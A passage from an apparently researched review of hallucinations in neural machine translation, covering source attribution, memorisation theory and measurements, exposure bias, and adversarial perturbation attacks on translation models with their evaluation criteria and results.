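These results conflict with the slightly higher source share in Xu and colleagues' pairs. The two studies used different attribution methods, languages and models, and neither applied both methods to the same outputs. The 15-token limit could also matter, because if a hallucination's source share drops mainly later in the output, Xu and colleagues would have missed it.

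Or both results may be correct because the two kinds of hallucination differ. After a small change to the source, the model may still rely on a few source tokens, while in a complete natural hallucination it may ignore the source and produce a familiar sentence. Xu and colleagues' evidence shows that a hallucination can occur without a low source share. It doesn't support their broader claim that the hypothesis fails for hallucinations that a model generates itself, because Dale and colleagues also studied hallucinations of that kind.

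Language models can also hallucinate by copying text in their prompt other than the source. Zaranis, Guerreiro and Martins (2024), in *Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation*, studied models with 7 billion parameters whose prompts included five example translations. In one case, a version of Llama 2 adapted for translation copied the first example's translation word for word. The source sentence contributed only about a quarter as much to the output as that example did. As in older models, the output was fluent but completely unrelated to the source.

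### Damaged input in other Transformers

Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, asked more broadly what Transformers do with input that makes little sense. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that break a model's internal vectors down into a large set of "concepts", only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these concepts correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a type of object.

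Suresh and colleagues shuffled the words of ordinary texts and fed the result to Pythia, a small language model with 160 million parameters. The shuffled text activated more concepts than the original, with an average of 81 extra concepts in the most affected layer when they shuffled single words. The effect was smaller when they kept longer stretches of text together. An image model behaved similarly when they shuffled pieces of a picture. They take this to mean that the models impose familiar structure on input that lacks it.

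In another experiment, they had Gemma 2B, another small language model, summarise 1,006 articles, then tried to predict how unfaithful each summary would be from the concepts active in the article. Their predictions explained about 27% of the variation in an automatic hallucination score. They could also predict whether a summary would score above or below the median with 73% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When they switched off the 10 concepts most closely linked to hallucination, the average score for the worst quarter of the summaries fell from 0.91 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of that improvement could be chance if the model's summaries vary between attempts, since the worst results tend to improve on a second try.

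The study supports the idea that a hallucination can begin while the model is processing its input, before it writes anything. It is only indirect evidence about translation, because shuffling every word is a far greater disturbance than deleting five letters, and the articles in the summary experiment weren't damaged at all. The results don't contradict the narrow use of the source in the hallucinations Xu and colleagues studied, because a model could activate many concepts while reading a sentence but use only a few of its tokens to translate it. A closer test would compare the active concepts in a translation model before and after a single misspelling, and check whether any new ones match the subject of the hallucinated text.

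## Memorised training sentences as an explanation

Inserting the same words causes hallucinations much more easily in some sentences than in others. Raunak and colleagues proposed that the fragile sentences are mostly ones the model has memorised from its training data, meaning that it learned their translations individually and could not have worked them out from its other training examples. Their proposal builds on a theory of why neural networks memorise.

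### Why memorising can help

Neural networks often fit nearly every training example, including mislabelled ones, and still do fairly well on new data. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, attributes this to the distribution of real data, in which a few kinds of example are common and a great many are rare. The rare kinds, known as the long tail, together make up a large part of the data, so a training set contains many examples that are the only one of their kind.

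In translation, such an example could be an idiom. Germans say that someone who overlooks the obvious has tomatoes on their eyes. If this idiom occurs once in the training data, a model that memorises its translation can handle it next time, while a model that relies on general patterns will translate it literally. Another sentence that occurs once may never come up again, in which case memorising it is useless. The two kinds of sentence can't be distinguished from a single example, so the model does best by memorising both.

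Feldman turned this into a lower limit on the error of any learning method:

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{lowest possible error}+\tau\cdot E[\text{one-off training examples it gets wrong}]$$

Here $\tau$ is the average frequency of a kind of example, given that the training data contain exactly one of it. Feldman works through a case with 50,000 training examples and 50,000 kinds, where the frequency of each kind is proportional to one divided by its rank. In that case $\tau$ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the training examples (8,500) are the only one of their kind. If there are ten equally likely labels, a learner that guesses the labels of these examples gets nine in ten wrong, which adds

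$$8{,}500\times 0.9\times\frac{0.47}{50{,}000}\approx 0.07$$

to the error. The lowest possible error in this case is about 15%, so refusing to memorise would raise it to about 22%.

*What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) reports evidence for the theory in image recognition. Models substantially memorised about 32% of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Removing those images lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size.

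The theory is about classification, where each example has one correct label, but a sentence has many acceptable translations. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) points out that Raunak and colleagues assume, without testing it, that the theory holds for translation. The theory also explains only why a model would memorise a sentence, not why an extra word should then ruin the translation. A memorised translation plausibly depends on the exact source sentence. If the source changes, the model may no longer retrieve the translation, and its general knowledge may be too weak to produce another.

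### Measuring memorisation in translation

Feldman's memorisation value for a training example with input $x_i$ and label $y_i$ is

$$m_i=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i]-\Pr[h^{-i}(x_i)=y_i]$$

where $h$ is a model trained on all the data and $h^{-i}$ is a model trained on everything except example $i$. The value is close to 1 if the model gets the example right only when it has trained on it. It is close to 0 if the example makes no difference, either because the model can do without it or because the model never learns it.

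Leaving out one example at a time would require retraining the model for every example. Feldman and Zhang instead trained each model on a random 70% of the data, so every model provides evidence about all the examples, those it trained on and those it didn't. They used 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each of two smaller datasets.

Raunak and colleagues adapted this method to translation. A model rarely reproduces a reference translation word for word, so they replaced the probability of a correct label with a score $M$ for the overlap between the model's translation and the reference:

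$$m_i=\operatorname*{mean}_{k:\,i\in S_k}M(h_k(x_i),y_i)-\operatorname*{mean}_{k:\,i\notin S_k}M(h_k(x_i),y_i)$$

$S_k$ is the training set of model $k$, and $h_k(x_i)$ is that model's translation. $M$ was BLEU, chrF or exact match. BLEU counts matching sequences of words, while chrF counts matching sequences of characters. Exact match is 1 if the translation is identical to the reference and 0 otherwise.

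They trained ten Transformers, each on about 101,000 of 160,000 German–English sentence pairs. On average, a pair was therefore left out of between three and four of the training sets, and they ignored any pair left out of fewer than two. The resulting estimates are rough compared with Feldman and Zhang's.

The most memorised pairs look odd. One, with a memorisation value of 0.94, translates "mjam, mjam, mjam, mjam" as "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble". A model would be unlikely to produce "gobble" unless the pair was in its training data. Others are a list of powers of two and an exchange that alternates between "move" and "no".

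Badly mismatched pairs can have low memorisation values. One German sentence, meaning "and we had no idea where he was", was paired with an English sentence about a technological problem being solved, and the pair's value was only 0.08. The models had apparently failed to learn this pair even when trained on it. Dankers, Titov and Hupkes (2023) found the same tendency in a much larger study, *Memorisation Cartography*. Memorised sentences are therefore not simply the faulty training data that Raunak and colleagues blame for natural hallucinations.

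### The perturbation experiment

Raunak and colleagues compared the 100 training sentences with the highest memorisation values with 100 random sentences from the rest of the training set. They inserted the same 30 common words at the start of every sentence, one at a time, and repeated the comparison for each way of calculating the memorisation value.

| Score used for the memorisation value | Memorised sentences that hallucinated | Comparison sentences that hallucinated | Hallucinations from memorised sentences | Hallucinations from comparison sentences |
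|---|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 51 of 100 | 1 of 100 | 431 | 1 |
| BLEU | 42 of 100 | 2 of 100 | 180 | 2 |
| Exact match | 8 of 100 | 4 of 100 | 30 | 5 |

With chrF and BLEU, the gap is far too large to be chance. The number of hallucinations also rose steadily as Raunak and colleagues raised the minimum memorisation value for selecting sentences. Noise in these values is unlikely to have produced the gap, since it would tend to mix the two groups. When they limited the comparison to sentences missing from the training data of at least four models, for which the values are more reliable, none of the comparison sentences caused a hallucination.

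With exact match, the difference between eight sentences and four could easily be chance. Raunak and colleagues observe that the gap shrinks as the score gets coarser, probably because exact match does not distinguish memorising a translation from memorising its wording. Suppose the models write "It is very cold today" if they trained on that sentence and "Today it is very cold" if they didn't. The exact-match value is 1, the maximum, even though both translations are correct. With chrF the value would be much lower, because the two versions share most of their character sequences.

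They also compared the decoder's attention weights in its last layer. For a single output token, the entropy of the weights is

$$H=-\sum_j\alpha_j\log\alpha_j$$

which is low if the decoder concentrates on a few source tokens and high if it spreads its attention widely. The average was 1.85 for the memorised sentences and 2.70 for the others. The last source token received 35% of the attention in memorised sentences and 25% in the others. Raunak and colleagues take this as further evidence for a link, because hallucinations often have a similarly narrow attention pattern. It is weak evidence. Attention weights are a poor guide to what a model uses, and entropy depends on sentence length, since a short sentence has fewer tokens to attend to. The researchers don't report the lengths of the two groups.

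### Does memorising a sentence make it fragile?

Xu and colleagues later summarised this result as showing that memorised samples cause hallucinations under perturbation. The experiment shows only a correlation between the two, which could have several other explanations.

The quality filter drops any sentence whose original translation is poor, and memorised sentences almost certainly pass it more often. Their memorisation values are above about 0.6, so models that trained on them must score at least that much on average. Raunak and colleagues don't report how many sentences passed in each group, but the filter can't explain the gap in hallucination rates. Even if only 20 of the 100 comparison sentences had passed, one hallucination would be a rate of 5%, compared with at least 51% for the memorised sentences.

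A more serious concern is that the test tends to flag correct translations whose wording has changed. Memorised translations are especially prone to this error, because their wording is often not what the model would otherwise produce. If an extra word stops the model from retrieving "gobble, gobble, gobble, gobble", it might write "yum, yum, yum, yum" instead, which is a good translation of "mjam" but would count as a hallucination. Raunak and colleagues print none of the 431 perturbed translations, so it is unclear how many are really detached from their source.

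Memorised sentences also differ from ordinary ones in other ways that could make them fragile. Dankers and colleagues calculated memorisation values for 1 million sentence pairs for each of five target languages, using 40 models per language. Sentences with high values tended to be longer and to contain rare words and words that the tokenizer splits into many pieces. Such words might be hard to translate reliably whether or not the model has memorised the sentence.

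*Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* offers some support for this alternative. The study predicted the words of the translation directly from the vectors of the source tokens, before any encoder layer had processed them. Its accuracy was 39.0% on a set of talks but only 28.6% on the sentences that led to hallucinations. Most of the gap was therefore present before encoding, as expected if the model had learned poor vectors for some of the words. However, the study deliberately excluded altered sentences, and some of the sentences it flagged as hallucinations may just have had very free reference translations, which are harder to predict from the source.

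The best way to separate these explanations would be to test the same odd sentences in models that had trained on them and models that hadn't. If memorising causes the fragility, only the models that had trained on the sentences should hallucinate easily. Dankers and colleagues came close to doing this for English–Dutch translation. They ran a version of the 2018 insertion test on 1,000 sentences and recorded which ones could be made to trigger hallucinations. Sentences with high memorisation values did so more often in models trained on them, but not in models trained on other data.

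This is the strongest evidence that memorising matters in itself, but the quality filter could produce the same pattern. By definition, models translate a sentence with a high memorisation value poorly when they haven't trained on it. If the researchers dropped poor original translations, as the 2018 group did, they would have removed many of these sentences from the second group of models' results. A low hallucination rate for those models may mean only that few such sentences were left to perturb.

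Dankers and colleagues also found that, when they removed groups of training sentences, removing those with high memorisation values generally harmed the model most. They then selected a new training set from 30 million pairs, choosing pairs whose features predicted a favourable balance between performance with and without training on them. The resulting models hallucinated less under perturbation than models trained on a random selection of the same size. Deleting memorised sentences from the training data would therefore be a poor remedy, since a sentence that is itself fragile may still help the model translate others.

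The small size of the original experiment is another limitation. The models had 42 million parameters, or about 400 for every training pair, which leaves plenty of room to memorise. Raunak and colleagues argue that larger collections also contain many rare words, so larger models should have the same problem. That is a reasonable argument for memorisation, but it doesn't establish how often perturbing memorised sentences would cause hallucinations in a model trained on tens of millions of pairs. Repeating the experiment on a language model would be expensive, and *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of measurement as less practical than its alternatives because it requires retraining.

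### Sentences the model has never seen

A model can hallucinate on a sentence it has not memorised. The 2018 group used sentences from a public test set, which should not have been in the training data, and still made its recurrent model hallucinate on 73% of them. Xu and colleagues took their examples from training sentences, so those examples can't show whether this happens.

The comparison group in Raunak and colleagues' experiment gives a rough idea of how fragile ordinary sentences are. With chrF, it produced one hallucination in at most 3,000 attempts. If each insertion independently had a one in 3,000 chance of causing a hallucination, the roughly 1,200 insertions available in the 2018 experiment would cause hallucinations in about 33% of sentences, compared with 15% for the small Transformer of 2018. An estimate based on a single hallucination could be several times too high or too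 low, and the models and insertion positions differ. But the estimate shows that a rate like 15% is possible without any memorised sentences.

The memorisation account could still apply to an unseen sentence that resembles a memorised one, because the model might retrieve the memorised translation instead of translating the new sentence. *Finding Memo* (Raunak and Menezes, 2022) studied this directly, using a different definition of memorisation that doesn't require training many models. Raunak and Menezes call a sentence extractively memorised if the model produces its exact training translation after seeing at most 75% of the source.

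Their model was a large Transformer trained on 48.2 million English–German pairs. It had memorised 520 (0.25%) of 208,242 training sentences. One was "Why study in Peru? Spanish Courses", whose German translation in the training data left out "Spanish Courses". The model gave the same translation when the sentence ended in "University Courses" or "Summer Courses". When the researchers changed the first word to "You", it translated the whole sentence.

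Raunak and Menezes found that this pattern was general by replacing one word at a time with another that fitted the context. The model still produced the memorised translation in 52% of cases when the changed word was in the part of the source it didn't need for that translation, 17% when the word was in the part it needed, and 8% when it was the first word. Commercial systems had the same weakness. In October 2022, Google Translate rendered "ladies and doctors" at the end of a formal greeting as "meine Damen und Herren" ("ladies and gentlemen").

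These errors are almost the opposite of perturbation-induced hallucinations, because the translation changes too little when the source changes. The usual test would record the translation as perfectly stable. However, the errors show that a model can produce a memorised translation for sentences it has not seen, and that this depends heavily on how the source begins.

Raunak and Menezes used this dependence to repair translations. They put an exclamation mark before each of the 520 memorised sentences, translated the sentences again, and removed the mark from the output. This changed the translation for 339 of them (65%). The average score on an automatic quality metric that needs no reference translation rose from 54.57 to 84.00. The exclamation mark worked best of the five symbols they tried.

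Inserting a token at the beginning of memorised sentences caused hallucinations in the 2021 experiments but improved translations in the 2022 experiments. These results are compatible if the extra token mainly stops the model from reproducing the memorised translation. The new output would then depend on what else the model has learned. A model trained on 48.2 million sentence pairs can usually translate the sentence from general patterns, while one trained on about 100,000 may have learned too few of these patterns to do so. No experiment has tested this explanation by running both procedures on the same model.

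The two definitions also select different sentences. Repeated sentences are more likely to be extractively memorised. In Raunak and Menezes' data, 0.17% of sentences that occurred once were memorised in this way, compared with 0.32% of those that occurred twice. Repetition tends to lower a sentence's memorisation value under Feldman's definition, because a model trained without one copy can learn from another. The extractive results therefore confirm that large translation models memorise, but not that rare, individually memorised sentences are fragile in these models.

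Later work on compressed models also found memorisation and hallucination rising together. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained small "student" models on the translations of a larger "teacher". The students had a 57% higher rate of extractive memorisation and produced 31% more repetitive hallucinations than models of the same size trained on the original human translations. The study didn't alter any source sentences, and it doesn't show that the hallucinations occurred on the memorised sentences.

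### Exposure bias

Memorisation may help to explain why a translation starts badly, but not why the model then continues with an unrelated sentence. Exposure bias could explain the continuation, because the decoder has not learned to continue from its own mistakes. *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) compares the probabilities that a model trained on medical texts gave to correct translations of texts on other subjects and to random medical sentences of the same length. The correct translation was clearly more probable only for the first few tokens. After that, the two were about equally probable, so the probabilities no longer favoured a return to the correct translation after a wrong start. The model hallucinated on 33% of sentences about unfamiliar subjects and 1% of medical ones. Minimum risk training, which lets the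 decoder learn from its own translations, lowered the 33% to 26%. On familiar subjects, the correct opening was much more probable than a wrong one, which may be why the model rarely hallucinated there. An inserted word could remove that advantage, especially if the model associated a memorised translation with the original opening. The two explanations would then be complementary, but Wang and Sennrich changed the subject of the text, not individual words, so their experiment doesn't test whether the two effects combine in this way.

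## How these hallucinations relate to adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model fail, usually by searching for a change that works. Much of the early work was on image classifiers, where tiny changes to the pixels can make a model mislabel a picture that looks the same to a person. A translation model that starts writing about hotel parking because one word was inserted seems to fail in the same way. But researchers who attack translation models mostly measure how much translation quality drops, and many of their successful attacks produce ordinary mistakes rather than hallucinations.

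### From images to sentences

An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but this doesn't work for sentences, as Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018) explain in *Seq2Sick*. There is no word halfway between "minister" and "bridge", and replacing a single word can change the meaning, so an attacker has to change as few words as possible. Cheng and colleagues tried treating words as continuous during the search, moving the word vectors freely and then substituting the nearest real word for each, but this never produced the keywords they wanted in 100 attacks on a summarisation model.

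Translation models also differ from image classifiers in their output. A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, and every label except the right one is an error. A translation model can produce an almost unlimited number of sentences, many of them acceptable. The bad ones range from a sentence with a wrong article to a text on another subject, so the attacker has to decide what counts as damage.

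In general form, the attacker looks for the altered sentence $\tilde{x}$ that does the most damage $D$ without differing too much from the original $x$:

$$\max_{\tilde{x}}\ D(\tilde{x})\quad\text{subject to}\quad d(x,\tilde{x})\le\varepsilon$$

Here $d$ measures the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ is the limit. In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's weights and use its gradients to estimate how each possible change would affect the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can't see the weights or gradients.

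The 2018 insertion experiment fits this description. The limit is one extra token, the damage is the loss of overlap with the original translation, and the search consists of trying tokens from a fixed list. The search is unoptimised, but the 73% rate reflects the worst of many attempts on each sentence. An optimised search should find bad cases with fewer attempts, though its results would be even less informative about how often an accidental change would cause one.

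### When a change counts as an attack

*On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes that an adversarial example should preserve the meaning of the source and destroy the meaning of the translation. Without the first condition, changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly" would count as an attack, even if the model translated both sentences correctly.

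They turned this criterion into a score. With $y$ for the reference translation, $y'$ for the original translation and $\tilde{y}$ for the perturbed one, the relative loss on the target side is

$$d_{\text{tgt}}=\max\left(0,\ \frac{s(y,y')-s(y,\tilde{y})}{s(y,y')}\right)$$

The success of the attack is this loss plus the similarity of the two source sentences:

$$S=s(x,\tilde{x})+d_{\text{tgt}}$$

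An attack succeeds if $S$ is above 1, meaning the translation has lost a larger share of its score than the source has lost of its similarity. For $s$, Michel and colleagues used chrF, a score based on character sequences, because it agreed with human judgements better than BLEU did. For French source sentences, the correlation with human judgements was 0.59 for chrF and 0.42 for BLEU. For English translations, it was 0.50 for chrF and 0.36 for BLEU.

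Take the invented sentence about the minister and the bridge, with "und" inserted at the beginning. The altered sentence still contains every character sequence of the original and only three extra letters, so the source similarity is about 0.98. Ignoring capitals, the original translation scores about 0.71 against the reference, "Tomorrow the minister opens the new bridge." The sentence about hotel parking scores about 0.15, since any two English sentences share some letters. The result is a clear success:

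$$S\approx 0.98+\frac{0.71-0.15}{0.71}\approx 0.98+0.79=1.77$$

Inserting "nicht" before the full stop instead still leaves the source similarity at about 0.95, although the sentence now means the opposite. If the model correctly adds "not" to its original translation, the score against the unchanged reference falls by only about 2%. $S$ is then about 0.97, so the formula correctly, but narrowly, avoids counting a successful attack. If the model had also reworded its correct translation enough to lose more than 5% of the score, the formula would have counted one.

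Whether adding an unrelated word preserves a sentence's meaning depends on the word. Michel and colleagues gave human raters a scale from 0 to 5, on which 4 means essentially equal meaning with some unnatural expressions and 2 means a difference in key information. A stray "und" ("and") would probably get a 4. "Nicht" ("not") would get a 2 at best. A stray noun such as "Hund" ("dog") is harder to score, because a reader would take it for a mistake but a translator could reasonably keep it.

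This uncertainty hardly matters for hallucinations, because adding one word to a sentence would not make a translation about hotel parking correct. It matters more when translation quality drops only slightly, because the model may have translated the altered sentence faithfully.

A success score above 1 also requires much less damage to the translation than a hallucination does. With "und", any loss above about 2% would be enough. When Michel and colleagues used gradients to choose up to three word replacements per sentence, the average loss was 15% to 27%, depending on the model, the language and the type of replacement, compared with 79% for the hotel sentence. Only replacements that swapped letters within a word had an average success score consistently above 1.

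One successful attack misspelled three words in a French sentence about people who reinvest their money in more lawsuits. The translation shrank to "de plus.", which is a severe failure but not a fluent sentence about another subject.

### Random noise and guided searches

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, attacked translation models without optimisation. They collected real spelling errors from Wikipedia edits and language learners' texts, then misspelled every word in a test set that had a recorded error, which altered about 40% of the German words. The BLEU score of a German–English system with byte pair encoding fell from 34.2 to 10.7. Replacing one letter in each word with a letter from a neighbouring key reduced the score to 0.6.

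They also gave three systems a German text with scrambled letters about people's ability to read such text. One system copied most of the German. Another wrote that Cambridge University is "one of the most important features" of Cambridge University, then repeated the phrase. The third mentioned the university and continued with crude oil, recycling and caps. These outputs resemble the failures in the 2018 experiment, but the change to the source was not small, since nearly every word was scrambled. The BLEU scores don't show how common each kind of failure was.

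Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, used gradients to choose the changes. Let $J$ be the model's training loss, which is high when the model gives low probability to the reference translation. If the attacker replaces character $a$ with character $b$, the loss changes by approximately

$$\Delta J\approx\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

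where $x^{(a)}$ and $x^{(b)}$ are the input values that stand for the two characters at that position. A single pass through the network and back gives this estimate for every possible replacement. Similar estimates exist for inserting, deleting and swapping characters.

The gradients helped surprisingly little when the aim was only to ruin the translation. With one character replaced in every word, the French–English BLEU score was 4.3 for guided replacements and 7.0 for random ones. For insertions, the scores were 4.7 and 4.9. Random changes can therefore be nearly as damaging as optimised ones. This may not hold for a single insertion, though, because attacking every word leaves so little translation quality that the two methods have little room to differ.

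Gradients made a bigger difference when Ebrahimi and colleagues tried to remove a particular word from the translation. For French, the gradient-guided attack needed 1.9 character changes on average and the random one 7.7. They could also make a chosen word appear in the translation. In one German sentence, a garbled spelling of "Psychotherapeut" changed "therapist" to "psychopath" and barely affected the rest of the translation. That error could harm the person described, but a test for near-zero overlap would miss it.

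The attack closest to a search for hallucinations is the "non-overlapping" attack of Cheng and colleagues. It tries to make the model's preferred word differ from the original translation at every position $t$:

$$\arg\max_v z_t(v)\neq y'_t\quad\text{for all }t$$

where $z_t(v)$ is the model's score for word $v$. They report high success rates after changing fewer than three words. However, the condition compares words position by position, so a harmless change in word order can almost satisfy it. "Tomorrow the minister will open the new bridge." and "The minister will open the new bridge tomorrow." have only the full stop in the same place. Cheng and colleagues also concluded that these models are harder to attack than image classifiers, because the changes usually have to be larger and easier to notice.

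Two later attacks put more effort into preserving the meaning of the source. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, trained an attacker by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues (2023), in *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models*, replaced each source token with a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary. Gradients can adjust these probabilities smoothly, which gets around the problem that words are discrete. The search minimises

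$$-\mathcal{L}_f(\tilde{x},y)+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sim}}(x,\tilde{x})$$

The first term rewards a high translation loss. The second penalises changes in meaning, measured using a language model's vectors for the words in context. Sadrizadeh and colleagues then drew 100 sentences from the final distributions and kept the one with the worst translation.

An attack counted as successful if it cut the BLEU score by more than half. By this measure, the attacks succeeded on 65% to 73% of sentences, depending on the model and target language, compared with 27% to 37% for an adapted version of Seq2Sick. As in the 2018 experiment, these are the best results of many attempts per sentence.

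In their printed example, the attack changed "working group" to "working Players" in a sentence about the Migration and Integration working group. In the German translation, the "Migration and Integration Working Players" tried to continue their discussions. The model left the strange name in English and translated the rest correctly, so this is not a hallucination. BLEU fell sharply mainly because the wording no longer matched the reference.

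### The attacks of 2026

In 2026, two groups at ETH Zurich developed attacks to create more difficult translation tests, because current systems score so well on standard tests that the results no longer separate them clearly. Both groups rewrote existing English texts to make them harder to translate.

Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to do the rewriting. GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several versions of the same text, and each version gets a reward $r_i$. Training then makes a version more or less likely according to how its reward compares with the group's:

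$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}$$

The main part of the reward is $5\,(q(x)-q(\tilde{x}))$, limited to between −2 and 2, where $q$ is the quality of the Italian translation as estimated by a reference-free version of COMET. In the most successful variant, $q$ is the average for two translation models. Smaller rewards encourage correct grammar and similar length and meaning.

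One source text described a celebrity's rebranding as "another valiant attempt to flog poshness to the little people". The trained model rewrote this as "another swell shot at slumming it with the common folk". The average estimated quality fell from 0.59 to about 0.50, which gives a reward of nearly 0.5. But the rewrite changes the meaning from selling luxury to ordinary people to slumming it with them, so it doesn't meet Michel and colleagues' criterion.

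The reward allows this kind of drift. A rewrite gets 0.5 if its sentence vector is similar enough to the original's and −0.5 if it isn't, weighted by 0.8. Losing the meaning therefore lowers the reward by 0.8, which the rewriter can recover by reducing the estimated quality by another 0.16. Zogaj and colleagues state that faithfulness to the original meaning was not an explicit objective.

On the 2025 WMT competition's test set, which was also used to train the rewriter, the average quality estimate fell from 0.63 to 0.48. Rewrites by the same language model before this training scored 0.64. On the 2024 test set, which was not in the rewriter's training data, the estimate fell from 0.74 to 0.54.

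Ten German speakers then rated translations into German, a language not used in training. Their average rating fell from 56.5 to 41.3 out of 100. Ratings of the English texts also fell, by about 7 points for naturalness and 3 for grammar. But among the rewrites, neither rating was significantly related to translation quality, so awkward English alone probably doesn't explain the drop.

When trained for too long, the rewriter learned to repeat certain phrases that lowered the quality estimate. By step 3,000, it had turned a remark about Guinness into "High-five" over and over, so Zogaj and colleagues used the version from step 2,000.

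They did not analyse which kinds of translation error the rewrites cause. They asked for idioms, wordplay and ambiguity in their prompt, so the rewrites probably cause overly literal translations. We can't tell from a lower average rating whether any translations were unrelated to their source.

*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup et al., 2026) provides better evidence on this point because it includes examples of failed translations. Its method replaces one token at a time, guided by the gradients of a model that predicts from the source text alone how hard that text will be to translate. The method keeps about 50 candidate texts at each step and favours grammatical ones. In one version, a second stage makes the result more fluent.

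This two-stage version doesn't try to keep the meaning. In one example, it started from "The Iraq Study Group presented its report at 12.00 GMT today." The first stage produced "bone sensitive shopping duo frontd its maya at keeping GMT today", and the second ended with "That odd old man insulted Marta at the market today." Comparing the translation of this new sentence with that of the original would make no sense, so Kalikman and colleagues judged each translation against its own source.

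The average score on xCOMET, a quality metric from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 to 0.82 across three translation systems and five target languages. Human ratings of translation quality fell from 3.8 to 3.4 out of 5, with overlapping margins of error. Ratings of how plausible the English was fell further, from 4.4 to 2.8.

Replacing two random words with common ones lowered the xCOMET score more than the two-stage attack did, for every system and language that Kalikman and colleagues tested. For NLLB, an encoder–decoder model, the score averaged over the five languages was about 0.64 with random replacements and 0.77 with the attack. The attack's optimised search also has to produce readable English, so it doesn't maximise damage. Random replacements often produce nonsense, and it is hard to say what a good translation of nonsense would be.

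The failures they describe are mostly ordinary errors. NLLB left out the word "joist", which made no sense in a sentence about a manufacturer's guarantee. It translated "it was my cable to assist you" into Czech as a statement about a telegram, and turned "a sorry investment" into an investment that had at first seemed a failure. In the worst example, it dropped a whole sentence and translated the next one. All of these translations stay on the subject of their source. The examples are only a selection, though, so there may be hallucinations among the rest.

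Kalikman and colleagues suggest that the altered words gave the encoder such unusual input that the decoder's attention skipped the missing sentence. That would resemble the narrow use of the source that Xu and colleagues found in hallucinations, but nobody has measured how the model used the source in these translations.

### What training on noise shows about the cause

If a model fails because it has never seen misspelled text, training on misspelled text should help. Belinkov and Bisk tested this by training separate German–English models on different kinds of error. The table gives the models' BLEU scores on clean text and on three kinds of noisy text.

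| Training text | Clean | Scrambled words | Keyboard errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 34.8 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| Scrambled words | 33.7 | 33.6 | 3.0 | 14.5 |
| Keyboard errors | 32.9 | 1.2 | 33.3 | 13.9 |
| Natural errors | 25.8 | 0.9 | 4.8 | 34.6 |
| All three kinds of error | 31.3 | 30.0 | 29.8 | 31.6 |

Each kind of training nearly solved the problem it targeted but helped very little with the others. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar pattern with inserted tokens.

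Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) got a more encouraging result in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*. They left 60% of the training words unchanged and made one random change to each of the others, by deleting, inserting, replacing or swapping letters. Their model had never seen the natural errors in the test set. When the German text contained as many of these errors as possible, affecting 39% of its words, this training raised the BLEU score from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering about half of the loss caused by the errors. The score on clean text fell by only 0.7.

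Training on noise seems to protect against new errors if they resemble those in the training data, which helps reconcile the two results. When Karpukhin and colleagues left deletions out of the training mix, the score dropped from 23.3 to 15.0. Belinkov and Bisk had not trained on artificial deletions or insertions, but missing letters made up about a third of the natural German errors they examined by hand. Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on all four types of edit and also saw a gain on natural errors, though a smaller one.

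Karpukhin and colleagues found that this protection had no clear benefit on Reddit posts, where slang and new words are a bigger problem than misspellings. The gain was just 0.2 BLEU when only 2.4% of the German words had errors.

The effect of training on altered sentences also depends on how they are altered. Michel and colleagues trained one model on sentences with swapped letters and another on sentences with unrestricted word replacements, keeping the original reference translations for both. In French–English translation, training on swapped letters made the model more robust to such swaps and left its chrF score on clean text almost unchanged. Training on unrestricted replacements lowered the clean-text score by about two points and gave no protection against swapped letters. Michel and colleagues attribute the drop to false training pairs, since the reference often no longer translates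 the altered source correctly.

These experiments suggest that much of the trouble with misspelled text begins in the encoder. The model trained on scrambled words did worse on keyboard errors than the one trained on clean text, so the models apparently learned to handle particular kinds of misspelling. If general decoder instability were the main problem, training on scrambled words should have helped the decoder recover from other errors too.

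This explanation fits inserted tokens less well because an insertion leaves the original words intact. A model that has learned to treat "Brcüke" as "Brücke" may not have learned to ignore a stray "und".

### The kind of failure and the amount of loss

Robustness researchers measure how much quality a translation loses, while hallucination researchers study how it fails, and a good result in one area doesn't imply a good result in the other. Karpukhin and colleagues gained nearly 11 BLEU points on German, for example, but that gain doesn't show whether their training prevented any hallucinations.

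An attack could search for hallucinations directly by looking for changes that preserve the source's meaning but produce a translation that shares almost no words with the original one, regardless of their position. This would be especially useful for models that almost never fail on random insertions, because it could show whether small changes that make them hallucinate don't exist or are just too rare to find by chance.

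## Whether large multilingual models and language models still fail this way

Large translation models still hallucinate after small changes to the source sentence, but only rarely when they translate the unchanged sentence well. The best evidence is the 2023 study of 31 languages by Guerreiro and colleagues, whose published version added GPT-4 to the preprint. Earlier experiments had mostly used small models that translate between two languages, and it was unclear whether their results would apply to large multilingual models.

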